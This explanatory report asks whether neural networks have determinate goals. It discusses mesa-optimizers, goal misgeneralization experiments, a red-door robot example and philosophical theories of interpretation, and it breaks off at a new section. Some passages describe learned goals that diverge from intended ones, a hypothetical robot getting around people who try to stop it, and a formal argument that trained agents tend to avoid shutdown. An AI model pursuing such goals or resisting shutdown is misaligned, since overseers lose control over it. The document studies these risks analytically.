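# Whether neural networks have determinate goal contents at all

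## What it means to ask what a network's goal refers to

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a camera image, and outputs other numbers, which a computer turns into a motor command or the next word of a sentence. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them over many rounds until the outputs score well on a measure the engineers chose.

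A trained network often behaves as if it wanted something. When a network playing a video game steers round obstacles towards a coin, we naturally say it is after the coin. The *goal content* is the object, state or property whose attainment would satisfy the goal, and it can be hard to identify. For example, a traveller who left her umbrella on a train might want that particular umbrella or just want to stay dry, and an identical umbrella from a shop would satisfy only the second goal. We can usually ask a person which they want, but a network that controls a robot's wheels contains no sentence stating its goal, and its past behaviour may fit several goal contents equally well. This matters because goals that fit the same past behaviour can lead to different behaviour in a situation that training did not include.

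### How a reward shapes a policy

Most of the standard examples come from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. A system observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical score. The *policy* is the mapping from what the system observes to what it does. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) defines it more exactly, as a probability distribution over actions given the current state. Language models fit this definition too: the state is the text so far, the actions are the words or word-pieces that could come next, and the model itself is the policy. The *reward function* is the rule that scores behaviour. In training, people write it. (The same term turns up in research that works backwards from behaviour, where a reward function is a hypothesis about what a system pursues.)

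The REINFORCE algorithm, one of the earliest of its kind, shows what the score does. In the account that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives of it, the system first plays through a number of episodes with its current weights. For each action that the system took, the algorithm works out which small change to the weights would have made that action more probable. It then multiplies these changes by the episode's *return*, the total reward, and moves the weights in the resulting direction:

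$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $J$ for the expected return, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, $a_{i,t}$ and $s_{i,t}$ for the action and state at step $t$ of episode $i$, and $R_i$ for that episode's return. Actions become more probable if they led to high returns and less probable if they led to low returns.

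The reward enters the formula only as the number $R_i$ that scales the update. The rule that produces this number stays outside the network, whether it is a line of code, a sensor in a doorway or a person with a button. After training, the engineers can delete this rule without changing how the system acts. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) builds a framework on this observation. It distinguishes what a system is optimized to do, which is its purpose, from what the system optimizes for, if anything.

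Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, went further and argued that reward is a schedule for reinforcing whatever computations led to it, not a statement of a goal. Turner limited the essay to methods like REINFORCE and granted that a system could still come to pursue reward for its own sake, as some people seem to. The safe conclusion is that a trained network may contain something that tracks reward, but training does not automatically put the reward function there. Whatever the trained system pursues, if anything, is its *learned goal*, and evidence is needed to connect that goal with the reward.

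### Programs with a written objective

Some programs do contain their objective in writing. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed scoring each position with a formula of this form:

$$f(P) = \sum_k v_k\,(n_k - m_k) + \text{smaller terms}$$

Here $n_k$ and $m_k$ are the numbers of pieces of kind $k$ that White and Black have on the board, and $v_k$ is the value of one such piece: 200 for a king, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight, and 1 for a pawn. The smaller terms deal with weak pawns and mobility. For each legal move, the program, playing White, computes the lowest $f$ that any Black reply can produce, then picks the move for which this value is highest. Anyone can find out what the program is aiming for by reading the line of code that defines $f$.

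Shannon's chess formula has no term for checkmate. He accounted for it artificially by giving the king a value of 200, and remarked that any number larger than all the other terms together would do. One can therefore argue about whether the program's goal is checkmate or a large sum, but not about which quantity it maximizes.

Modern chess engines have moved away from handwritten formulas for scoring positions. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source engine, removed theirs in version 16.1 and left the scoring to neural networks. Scoring and search are still separate. In the design that Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes, the network and the old formula both give a position a value, which a separate search uses to find the best move. It is hard to tell from the weights what the network has learned about good positions, but we know which part of the program does the scoring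 and how the rest uses the score.

A robot whose single network runs from camera to wheels has no part designed to represent a goal, but one might form during training. Hubinger and colleagues coined the term *mesa-optimizer* for a learned network that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. The engineers would have to look for that objective in the network, because they did not put it there.

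### The robot and the red door

Hubinger and colleagues also introduced the toy example behind much of the later discussion. Engineers train an agent to reach doors in a maze, and all the doors in training happen to be red. During training, a reward for reaching a door is therefore equivalent to a reward for reaching something red.

Engineers train a robot in a corridor with a red door at its north end. The robot always starts at the south end, and a sensor in the doorway sends a reward of 1 when the robot arrives. After thousands of attempts, the robot drives to the door every time. At least four descriptions of its goal fit this behavior: this particular door, any red thing, the north end of the corridor, or the reward signal itself.

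These candidates are *coextensive in training*, meaning that the same behaviour is best for all of them in every training situation. Each metre northward brings the robot nearer to all four, and it attains all four at the same moment. An engineer who had meant to reward the robot for reaching red things, or for reaching the north end, would have given the same returns $R_i$ in the same episodes. With the same starting weights and random choices, the update formula would then have produced exactly the same robot. Turner's general point is that training that selects for reward selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward.

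The candidates for what the goal refers to no longer coincide once the engineers change the corridor. The engineers could, for example, paint the door blue and rehang it at the south end, leave a red crate halfway along, and move the reward sensor to a panel in the side wall.

| Candidate goal | Where it leads in training | Where it leads in the altered corridor |
|---|---|---|
| This door | The north end | The blue door at the south end |
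| Any red thing | The north end | The crate |
| The north end | The north end | The bare north wall |
| The reward signal | The north end | The panel, if the robot can tell that the panel now pays |

The condition in the last row is needed because a goal produces behaviour only together with information about how to attain it. A robot pursuing reward might still drive to the wrong place if it lacks that information.

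The four candidates are far from a complete list. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, formally defined the whole collection. They divided the possible states of the world into those that the agent visited in training and those that it did not. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every assignment of rewards to states under which the trained agent's action in each visited state is the best one available. Training in the corridor does not constrain how a goal ranks states that the robot neither visited nor could have reached from there, so the set includes "this door, and otherwise the top of the nearest hill" and any number of stranger goals. Training is more likely to produce some of these goals than others. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, pointed out that which of two equally successful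 networks emerges depends on the architecture's built-in biases and on accidents such as the random starting weights. A network that learns colour more easily than shape may well end up following colour, but showing this requires an argument about networks as well as the reward record.

### Whether there is a goal, which goal it is, and whether there is a fact

Three questions about the robot are easy to confuse: whether it has any goal, which goal it has, and whether there is a fact about which goal it has.

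Having a goal takes more than producing a result. On Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents, so whether it qualifies depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but they deny that it is an optimizer because it runs no search; its designer did the searching. They add that one can always invent an objective to fit a thing's behavior, and a bottle cap perfectly maximizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Outside observers can easily misjudge whether a system is searching. The maze-solving program in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, for example, may be running a systematic search or a good collection of rules of thumb.

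Shah and colleagues chose a looser standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. They call behaviour "consistent with a goal" in some setting if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well there. The network need not represent the goal internally, and several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour.

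One of their cases shows how the looser standard can distinguish an agent that pursues an unintended goal from one that simply fails. An agent in a simulated 3D world was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its visual input upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, so there was no goal worth attributing to it. When they instead swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past the obstacles, even though it was repeatedly penalised. In that test it seemed to be pursuing a goal, but not the one the researchers had rewarded.

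The agent's goal could be "following the partner" or "visiting the spheres in the order the partner shows", since both fit its behavior. The agent received its past rewards as part of its input, so the fact that it kept following a partner that was wrong is evidence against reward being its goal. This doesn't rule out reward, because an agent that pursued reward might do the same if it had never had occasion to learn that partners can be wrong.

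The best-known real counterpart of the red door raises the same difficulty. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This rules out the coin as the goal, but later papers disagree about what the goal was. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says the agent learned to "go to the end of the level", while Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, say it learned to run rightward. A level that ended on the left would distinguish between these descriptions. The reward signal is another candidate and, as the title of the 2026 paper indicates, researchers try to measure whether current systems seek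 it.

No set of experiments directly settles whether there is a fact about what a network's goal refers to. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, illustrate the doubt with a mouse in a maze, which might be after this particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. More generally, one can describe a goal by a list of conditions, add another condition, and ask which list the animal is directed towards. They find no general way to tell, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This conclusion about measurement does not by itself show that the mouse's goal has no definite content, and they caution that failing to measure something is not evidence of its absence. How much weight the doubt deserves depends partly on whether goals are underlying causes that explain behaviour, as goal realism holds, or only a way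 of classifying behaviour, as goal reductionism holds.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Doubts about a network's goal content can concern either the evidence or the facts. *Underdetermination* means that the available evidence fits several goal contents, whether or not one of them is correct. *Indeterminacy* means that no fact of any kind makes one of those contents the correct one.

Suppose the engineers have only recordings of the robot's training runs. The recordings fit all four candidates, so they underdetermine the robot's goal. Now suppose that one group of units in the network responds to red and drives the wheels, and that nothing else in the network registers doors, compass directions or reward. If wiring of that sort can settle what a goal is about, then the robot is pursuing red things and the engineers don't know it yet. The goal is then underdetermined by their evidence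 but not indeterminate, and they could largely resolve their uncertainty by putting a red crate in the corridor and seeing whether the robot heads for it.

Suppose the engineers have finished their investigation. They know every weight and what the robot would do in any corridor anyone could build. They know, for instance, that if someone slips a red filter over the camera, the robot stops where it is, just as it does on arrival. Its goal may have been a red camera image, which it now has, or a red surface, which it mistakes the filter for. If nothing in the robot's wiring, training history or surroundings favours either reading, the content of its goal is indeterminate between them, and more testing cannot settle the question. A goal's content can be underdetermined by the evidence without being indeterminate, but indeterminacy always brings underdetermination, since evidence cannot establish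 a fact that does not exist.

### Two senses of "narrow"

People often call a system's goal narrow, usually to reassure, but they can mean quite different things. A goal has *referential narrowness* if it is about something limited, such as a position on one game board. It has *narrowness of reach* if it drives behaviour only in a limited range of situations.

Suppose the robot's goal refers only to this one door, which is about as narrow as reference can be. If the robot is switched on in another building and stands idle, its goal is also narrow in reach. If it instead looks for a way back to its corridor and gets around anyone who tries to stop it, its goal still refers only to the door but has enormous reach. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) comes close to this idea of reach when it discusses learned goals "which generalize to broad scopes".

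Krakovna and Kramar give a reason to take the combination seriously. They consider a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation that must choose between shutting down and carrying on. In the simplest case, its goal rewards exactly one of the unfamiliar states, and by carrying on it could reach any of $n$ states and return to each repeatedly. Shutting down is best only if shutdown is the rewarded state, so $n$ out of $n+1$ such goals favour avoiding shutdown, though each rewards only one state. Their theorem extends this proportion to goals that reward many states, provided that the agent gives enough weight to later rewards.

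The result depends on three strong assumptions: the agent has learned a goal, training draws this goal at random from the training-compatible set, and the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it knew in training. Real training does not draw goals at random in this way, so the fraction is not a forecast. The reasoning still applies to the robot, which cannot reach its door while it is switched off. The report later considers what "narrow" could mean if the content of a goal turns out to be indeterminate.

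The evidence on this question includes philosophical arguments about interpretation, arguments from how training builds networks, and mathematical proofs about what can be inferred from behaviour. Researchers have also devised formal measures of goal-directedness, run behavioural tests to distinguish between candidate goals, and searched for goals inside the network.

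## Philosophical arguments from interpretation

Philosophers disagreed about what makes a desire a desire for one thing rather than another long before anyone trained a neural network. On one family of theories, usually called *interpretationism*, an observer explains a system's behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires, and having a desire amounts to being correctly interpretable as having it. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, calls these theories shallow because they require nothing specific of the system's inner workings. Deep theories treat beliefs and desires as internal states that represent the world and cause behaviour.

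If interpretationism is right, engineers need only the best interpretation of the red-door robot's behaviour to know its goal. If two interpretations tie for best, no further fact determines which is correct.

### The intentional stance

Dennett set out the best-known version of the view in "Intentional Systems" (1971) and "True Believers" (1981). He distinguished the physical, design and intentional stances as three ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer taking the physical stance works from the thing's material state and the laws of physics. An observer taking the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring.

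To predict from the intentional stance, an observer works out which beliefs the system ought to have, given what it can perceive and what has happened to it, and which desires it ought to have, given its needs. The observer then predicts that the system will do whatever would be rational given those beliefs and desires. Frankish gives the example of a dehydrated animal that can see water. We expect it to walk to the water, unless we also think it believes there is a predator nearby. Someone playing against a chess computer reasons in much the same way, because nobody can trace its circuits between moves.

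For Dennett, a system really has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. Frankish explains that Dennett added a principle of parsimony. It requires that the stance give predictive power that the other stances cannot feasibly match, and that the observer not attribute richer contents than the predictions need.

The robot doesn't meet this standard in its training corridor. We can predict every run from the rule "it drives north until it reaches the end", without attributing a desire to it. We would start to have reason to attribute a goal if the robot also steered around crates, or found its way back after someone had carried it into a side room.

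Parsimony about contents limits what a goal can be said to be about. Dennett treated a thermostat as a very simple agent, but did not credit it with beliefs about rooms, temperatures and boilers, because it cannot tell these from anything else. At most, he thought, it believes that something is too something. In "True Believers" he imagined giving the thermostat more connections to the world, such as eyes to spot people shivering, some knowledge of geography and a way to order fuel. Each addition makes it harder to find a different setting in which the system would work equally well. Dennett thought that this would eventually leave one interpretation in practice, though never in principle.

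One worry is that goals then exist only in the mind of the observer. Dennett replied in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item. Suppose a picture consists of 900 black or white dots that form regular bars, except for nine dots of the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Ten bits are enough to pick out one dot among 900, so describing the picture as bars with nine exceptions takes about 90 bits plus the length of the rule for the bars. The bars are real in this sense even though the picture doesn't match them perfectly. Dennett thought of beliefs and desires as similar patterns in behaviour.

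Two observers can describe the same data differently, one using a simple rule with many exceptions and the other a more complex rule with fewer. Dennett accepted that they could attribute substantially different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions about her, without any deeper fact that made one of them right.

### Quine's argument for indeterminacy

Dennett was building on W. V. Quine's argument about translation in *Word and Object* (1960). Quine imagines a linguist studying a language that no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" would fit as well, because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Pointing doesn't help, for the same reason. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only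 after translating the local word for "same". If the linguist translates that word as "part of the same rabbit as", the speaker's answers also fit "rabbit part".

Quine held that two complete translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that even the whole truth about physics would not favour one of them. He was therefore arguing that translation is indeterminate, not only underdetermined by the linguist's evidence.

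In "Ontological Relativity" (1968), Quine gave a recipe for producing rival interpretations. Suppose an interpretation $I$ assigns an object $I(a)$ to each name $a$ and a set of objects $I(F)$ to each predicate $F$. Take any rule $\pi$ that pairs every object with exactly one object and leaves none out. Now define a new interpretation:

$$I'(a) = \pi(I(a)), \qquad I'(F) = \{\pi(x) : x \in I(F)\}$$

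The object $I(a)$ belongs to the set $I(F)$ exactly when $I'(a)$ belongs to $I'(F)$, so "$a$ is $F$" has the same truth value on both interpretations. If we treat words for relations in the same way, every other sentence also keeps its truth value. One of Quine's choices for $\pi$ pairs each thing with the rest of the universe. Under the new interpretation, a speaker who seems to be talking about a rabbit is talking about everything except the rabbit, and no sentence she accepts has become false.

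The argument extends to desires. If a speaker asks for a gavagai, handing her a rabbit also hands her undetached rabbit parts, so her satisfaction doesn't show which she wanted. An interpreter has even more freedom with a system that lacks language, because its behaviour is evidence only of its desires and beliefs in combination. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined the two together. On his definition, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. If the robot drives up to a red crate, it may want red things and believe the crate is red, or want doors and believe the crate is a door.

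### The constraints that Davidson and Lewis add

Donald Davidson took up Quine's problem in "Radical Interpretation" (1973). His main constraint was the principle of charity, which tells the interpreter to take speakers to be right about the world wherever that is plausible. If people say a sentence when it rains and deny it when the sky is clear, the interpreter should take it to mean that it is raining, not that the sun is shining and they are always wrong. Davidson also required a person's beliefs and preferences to be rationally coherent, and in later work he used decision theory to solve for beliefs, desires and meanings at the same time.

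Davidson doubted that any of this applies to a creature without language. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he discussed a dog that barks up an oak because it apparently thinks a cat is up there. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and he asked whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. He saw nothing in the dog's behaviour that could settle such questions. He concluded that only creatures with language have thoughts. By that standard the robot has no goal, and the engineers' question about its content doesn't arise.

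David Lewis's "Radical Interpretation" (1974) starts from the complete physical facts about a man called Karl and asks how they determine what he believes, wants and means. Lewis thought the correct interpretation must make Karl's behaviour rational, and must give him beliefs that his evidence supports and desires that make sense given his life history.

Lewis later argued, in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), that fitting behaviour in this way is not enough, because bizarre interpretations can fit equally well. Someone who seems to want a long life could also be interpreted as wanting a long life unless she was born on a Monday, and in that case a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Lewis excluded such interpretations by adding a preference for contents that involve *natural* properties, which mark real similarities between things. Being green, for example, is more natural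 than being green until some date and blue afterwards. He took this preference to be part of what makes a state a belief or desire about something, and not just a habit of interpreters.

The three philosophers also disagreed about what it would mean if several interpretations fit equally well. Quine thought no fact would decide between them. Davidson compared choosing between them to recording a temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where two different numbers state the same fact. Lewis thought a proof that two very different interpretations perfectly met all the known constraints would only show that we had not yet found them all.

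### Which candidates survive for the robot

Suppose the engineers put the robot in the altered corridor, and it drives to the red crate and stops. The constraints apply differently to its four possible goals: this door, any red thing, the north end and the reward signal.

| Constraint | What it removes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | None of the four | A suitable false belief makes driving to the crate a rational way to pursue any of them |
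| Charity about beliefs | This door and the north end, if the robot can tell doors from crates and knows where it is | Its evidence would not support the false beliefs that these candidates need |
| Charity about desires | None of the four | The robot has no needs, so there is nothing in particular that it ought to want |
| Parsimony about contents | The reward signal, if the robot never receives it as an input | The robot cannot distinguish reward from anything else |
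| Naturalness | "This door, and otherwise the top of the nearest hill", and similar inventions | Simpler contents fit the same behaviour |

Whether the principle of charity can rule out the door as the robot's goal depends on what the robot can perceive. If every door it saw was red, and it never had to attend to shape, then "red means door" is a reasonable conclusion from its evidence, and the door remains a candidate. Charity alone cannot exclude it. The engineers would have to show that the robot can recognize a door by its shape, which they might do with further tests or by looking inside the network.

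The reward signal is hard to rule out for a similar reason. A robot that receives reward as an input has always received it at something red, so it could reasonably expect to receive it at the crate. Lewis's preference for natural properties also helps less with the four plain candidates than with the invented ones. It is not obvious whether being red, being a door or being at a certain place is the most natural property, and if physics sets the standard, it might well be location.

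If the robot cannot perceive rewards but can recognize doors, "any red thing" is the best interpretation left. The robot's stopping at a red filter did not settle whether this means red surfaces or red camera images. Under Dennett's principle, the interpreter should not choose the more specific content when the robot's behaviour does not require it. On his view, the robot has a goal with a rather vague content, much as the thermostat believes only that something is too something.

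### Interpreting language models

Interpreters have far more behaviour to work with in language models than in the robot. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say that a good explanation of behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires should be accurate, should make predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently, and should make those predictions easy to derive. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is easy to use but has little predictive power, because we cannot tell independently when an apple wants to fall. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, might convince someone for an hour that it has beliefs, but treating it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better.

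Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists have a case for saying that modern language models have beliefs and desires. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may then say that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation in terms of the network's weights would be correct but nearly impossible to use, while "it believes that Lu is a French history professor" predicts much of what the model will write. Such an explanation can still work when the model invents some facts. For example, a model that wrongly places Lu at Harvard will probably also give Lu an office in Cambridge. But interpretationists would deny that a model had any beliefs if it gave radically inconsistent answers about everything.

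Lederman and Mahowald's more distinctive argument concerns new names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person, and state true facts using only the new name. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If nobody in the training text used the name for him, as the task requires, it cannot have inherited this reference from that text. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone with it. Lederman and Mahowald considered whether the necessary intentions might belong to the people who rated the model's outputs, the developers, the person who wrote the prompt, or the reader. They found problems with each suggestion. For instance, the new name would still seem to refer to Robespierre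 even if a random process had produced the prompt. They conclude that such cases are some evidence that models have intentions of their own.

Even if the argument gives a reason to credit the model with an intention, the example doesn't settle what that intention is about. Lederman and Mahowald note that the model might intend to refer to Robespierre, or to whatever "Robespierre" refers to, and that many other explanations are possible.

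Frankish applies Dennett's stance to the same kind of system and finds many beliefs but only one goal. He asked ChatGPT questions about the wedding of the novelist Balzac. One could predict the general drift of its answers by assuming it believed that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. But Frankish found no grounds for saying that the model wanted to inform him. An interpreter using Dennett's method assigns a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and a language model has no needs that informing people would meet. Frankish argues that, on the simplest interpretation, the model wants to play a "chat game", in which the player gives responses that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation.

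One rival to this interpretation is that the model wants to predict the next word, which is closer to how its developers trained it. Frankish allows that both interpretations may correspond to real patterns, but he thinks the next-word version is much less useful because it requires very detailed beliefs about sequences of words. He is less concerned about a similar choice between beliefs. The model might believe that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, or that the *sentence* saying so is a good one to use in the game. Frankish suspects that these two schemes would predict equally well and, like Quine and Davidson, would then treat them as two notations for the same thing.

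### Whether models are stable enough to have desires

To interpret a system as having desires, we need to find a pattern in its behaviour that those desires would describe, and it is not clear that language models show one. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. A small change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one end by many different means.

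They suggest two replies an interpretationist might give. The first is that each conversation creates a separate agent. When a user asks for a game of chess, the resulting agent wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry, even if the same model wrote poetry for someone else the day before. The second is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, in every conversation. If so, its conflicting statements would show that it sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

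Both replies could be right about a given game of chess, since a user who asks for a good opponent is pleased to get one. The goals of winning and pleasing the user then lead to the same moves, as with the robot's door and its redness. They lead to different moves when a user would clearly rather win than lose, so tests could narrow at least this disagreement.

Software agents that plan and carry out long programming tasks have strengthened the case for attributing desires to neural networks. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that such an agent breaks a task into parts, runs tests and changes its approach when something fails, and that this behaviour is easy to describe in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. But the user's instructions set the agent's objectives, and it typically starts each session without memories of earlier ones. Its behaviour also reflects its original training,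 later fine-tuning and the current prompt, with no clear ranking among them. If its apparent goals are a mix of tendencies from these sources, attributing a coherent set of desires to it explains less. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether such agents have desires.

*What Do LLMs Want?* reports that most of the models it examined favoured equal splits when dividing money in simple economic games. Changing the framing of the prompt, for example by hiding the social context, reliably moved them towards maximizing their own payoff. Giving a model a persona had less effect. A preference for equality therefore describes these models' behaviour fairly well under one framing, but is a poor guide to their behaviour in general.

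*Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a more direct test. When researchers offer models pairs of outcomes, the models report preferences that look consistent, for example about the number of lives saved. The experiment tested whether models would also produce better work when that could help achieve an outcome they had said they preferred. They did not, although the quality of their work did change when a prompt urged them to try harder or asked them to play a role. Since the models could vary their effort, this is good evidence that the reported preferences don't motivate them in the way Stalnaker's definition requires. They might still have other desires that nobody asked about.

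### The argument that models lack the necessary intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the idea that useful interpretation is enough for meaning. They begin with ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would say that her statement was false, even though her listeners could easily interpret it as true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that her intention helps determine what she said. They extend this to all language, since any string of sounds or letters could have meant something else, and a speaker has to be following one set of conventions rather than another.

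They then argue that language models have no such intentions, not even the implicit kind that a child has but cannot describe. One reason is that models break text into fragments, many of which are not meaningful units. Another is that training rewards only predicting these fragments. They conclude that there is "no fact of the matter" about what a model's "bat" means. Readers supply a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text, and they can still learn from it.

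Their conclusion about the meaning of outputs has a consequence for goals. If a model's sentences have no meaning of their own, then "I want to help you" does not report a desire to help. They do not rule out implicit intentions, but they say that if a model has any, it intends to predict the missing piece of text. That is still a claim about the content of a goal, so the argument would need a further step to show that a model's goals have no determinate content.

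Their technical argument is weaker than their philosophical one. They argue that a model cannot distinguish the two meanings of "bat" because it encodes the word as the same list of numbers each time. But the encoding is the same only at the network's first step. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each layer then updates the numbers for a word using the words before it. By the later layers, "bat" in a sentence about caves may have a very different encoding from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. This removes one reason for thinking that neither encoding could refer to anything, though it does not prove that either does.

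Other replies hold that reference depends less on the speaker's own intentions. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a word can get its reference from the community that uses it. Someone who has read only one false statement about the mathematician Peano can still use his name to say something false about him, and perhaps a language model can too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. A person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever don't require intentions and say that a system can refer to whatever was the dominant cause of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a common name such as "Muhammad" may have no dominant cause, or that the dominant cause may be a famous boxer even when the model is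 discussing someone else's credit score.

The designers' intentions might also determine what a model's outputs or goals are about. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's outputs can be meaningful and true even if nothing connects its names to the people who used them before, and the essay's subtitle points to "design intention". Lederman and Mahowald had already raised a difficulty for appeals to the creators' intentions. If one team built a model to measure the probability of sentences and another built an identical model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the second produced meaningful text. The proposal has a further problem when applied to goals. If the designers' intentions fixed what a learned goal is about, the robot would be pursuing the door simply because the engineers meant it to, even as it drove past the door to reach a crate.

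Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language with the same grammar as English but quite different meanings. They argue that if its speakers had written exactly the same texts as English speakers, a model trained on those texts would have ended up with the same weights. They use this to answer Lederman and Mahowald's earlier claim that a model's text can inherit meaning from its training data because training makes the model sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the model is sensitive only to statistical patterns that happen to accompany intelligibility.

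The robot's training has the same structure, since engineers who meant to reward redness would have produced the same robot. Both systems might still have determinate contents. Hilary Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) describes two people who are internally identical but live on planets whose rivers contain different liquids. Putnam argued that each person's word "water" refers to the local liquid. If he is right, systems with identical weights can have different contents, provided that something outside the system can fix the content.

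### Whether the indeterminacy would spread to people

Quine's argument was originally about people, so anyone who uses it to show that networks lack determinate goals has to explain why human goals are more determinate. Hattiangadi and Schoubye face this problem too. They say that Sita's word refers to a mammal because her concept of a bat does, and that such concepts correspond to things in the world. But Quine's recipe applies to any system of correspondences, including one between concepts and animals. Something must block the recipe in Sita's case, and language models must lack it.

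Frankish answers that people do much more than talk. He concedes that if we had only someone's words to go on, it might be simplest to interpret her as playing the chat game. But she also eats, works and looks after her children, and an interpreter has to attribute a much wider range of desires to her to make sense of all this together with what she says. People also have needs, which give the interpreter some idea of what they ought to want. These considerations greatly narrow the range of reasonable interpretations. They don't eliminate Quine's rival interpretations, which fit non-verbal behaviour as well as speech. A robot with a long and varied life could also acquire much of the same advantage.

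A more absolute defence appeals to consciousness. John Searle argued in 1987 that Quine's conclusion must be wrong because each of us knows from the inside that by "rabbit" we mean rabbits and not rabbit parts. If conscious experience fixes what our thoughts are about, then human goals have determinate contents, but those of an unconscious network may not. Quine would reply that "by 'rabbit' I mean rabbits" is true in anyone's own language, however outsiders interpret it. The defence would also make the content of a network's goals depend on whether the network is conscious, which is no easier to establish. Goldstein and Levinstein set aside theories of this kind partly because it is hard to say whether an AI system could have the relevant properties.

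Another approach grounds content in the history that selected a state for its effects. Evolution and training both involve selection, so this approach would not automatically favour people over networks. Lewis's preference for natural properties does not favour people either, because if it counts against bizarre interpretations of a person, it also counts against bizarre interpretations of a network.

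Goldstein and Levinstein also mention, but do not pursue, the possibility that language models are so unlike the minds we know that there is no determinate fact about how our existing concepts apply to them. The word "desire" would then be indeterminate when applied to language models, but not necessarily when applied to people, because people are our clearest examples of things with desires.

### How much the argument establishes

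The rival interpretations in Quine's argument agree about everything a system would do. A robot that wants rabbits and a robot that wants undetached rabbit parts will chase the same animals in every possible situation. This kind of indeterminacy can be complete and still make no difference to engineers who want to know where their robot will go. The choice between the door and the red crate does make a difference to them, because a robot that pursues doors and one that pursues red things will sooner or later drive to different places. Quine showed that the first kind of choice may have no answer, but he gave no reason to think the same of the second.

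Dennett's version is closer to the engineers' concern because his two observers can disagree about future behaviour. They disagree because each treats different parts of the record as noise, which is possible only if neither interpretation fits the system perfectly. The robot that drives to the crate every time leaves little room for such disagreement, but a language model that shares money equally under one prompt and keeps it under another leaves much more. One observer could say that the model values equality and is easily distracted, and another that it follows whatever the prompt suggests. More experiments would show how often each observer is wrong, but if their error rates were about equal, a follower of Dennett would say that both descriptions were equally good.

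## Arguments from training and from how networks are built

When two interpretations fit everything a system does equally well, observing more of its behaviour cannot settle which is right, but other facts might. Training rewarded some of the red-door robot's actions, so perhaps its goal is whatever training shaped it to achieve. Its network might also contain a part that represents a goal. Philosophers have developed the first approach, which appeals to a system's history, in most detail, and the animal they most often use as an example is the frog.

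### How selection could give a state its content

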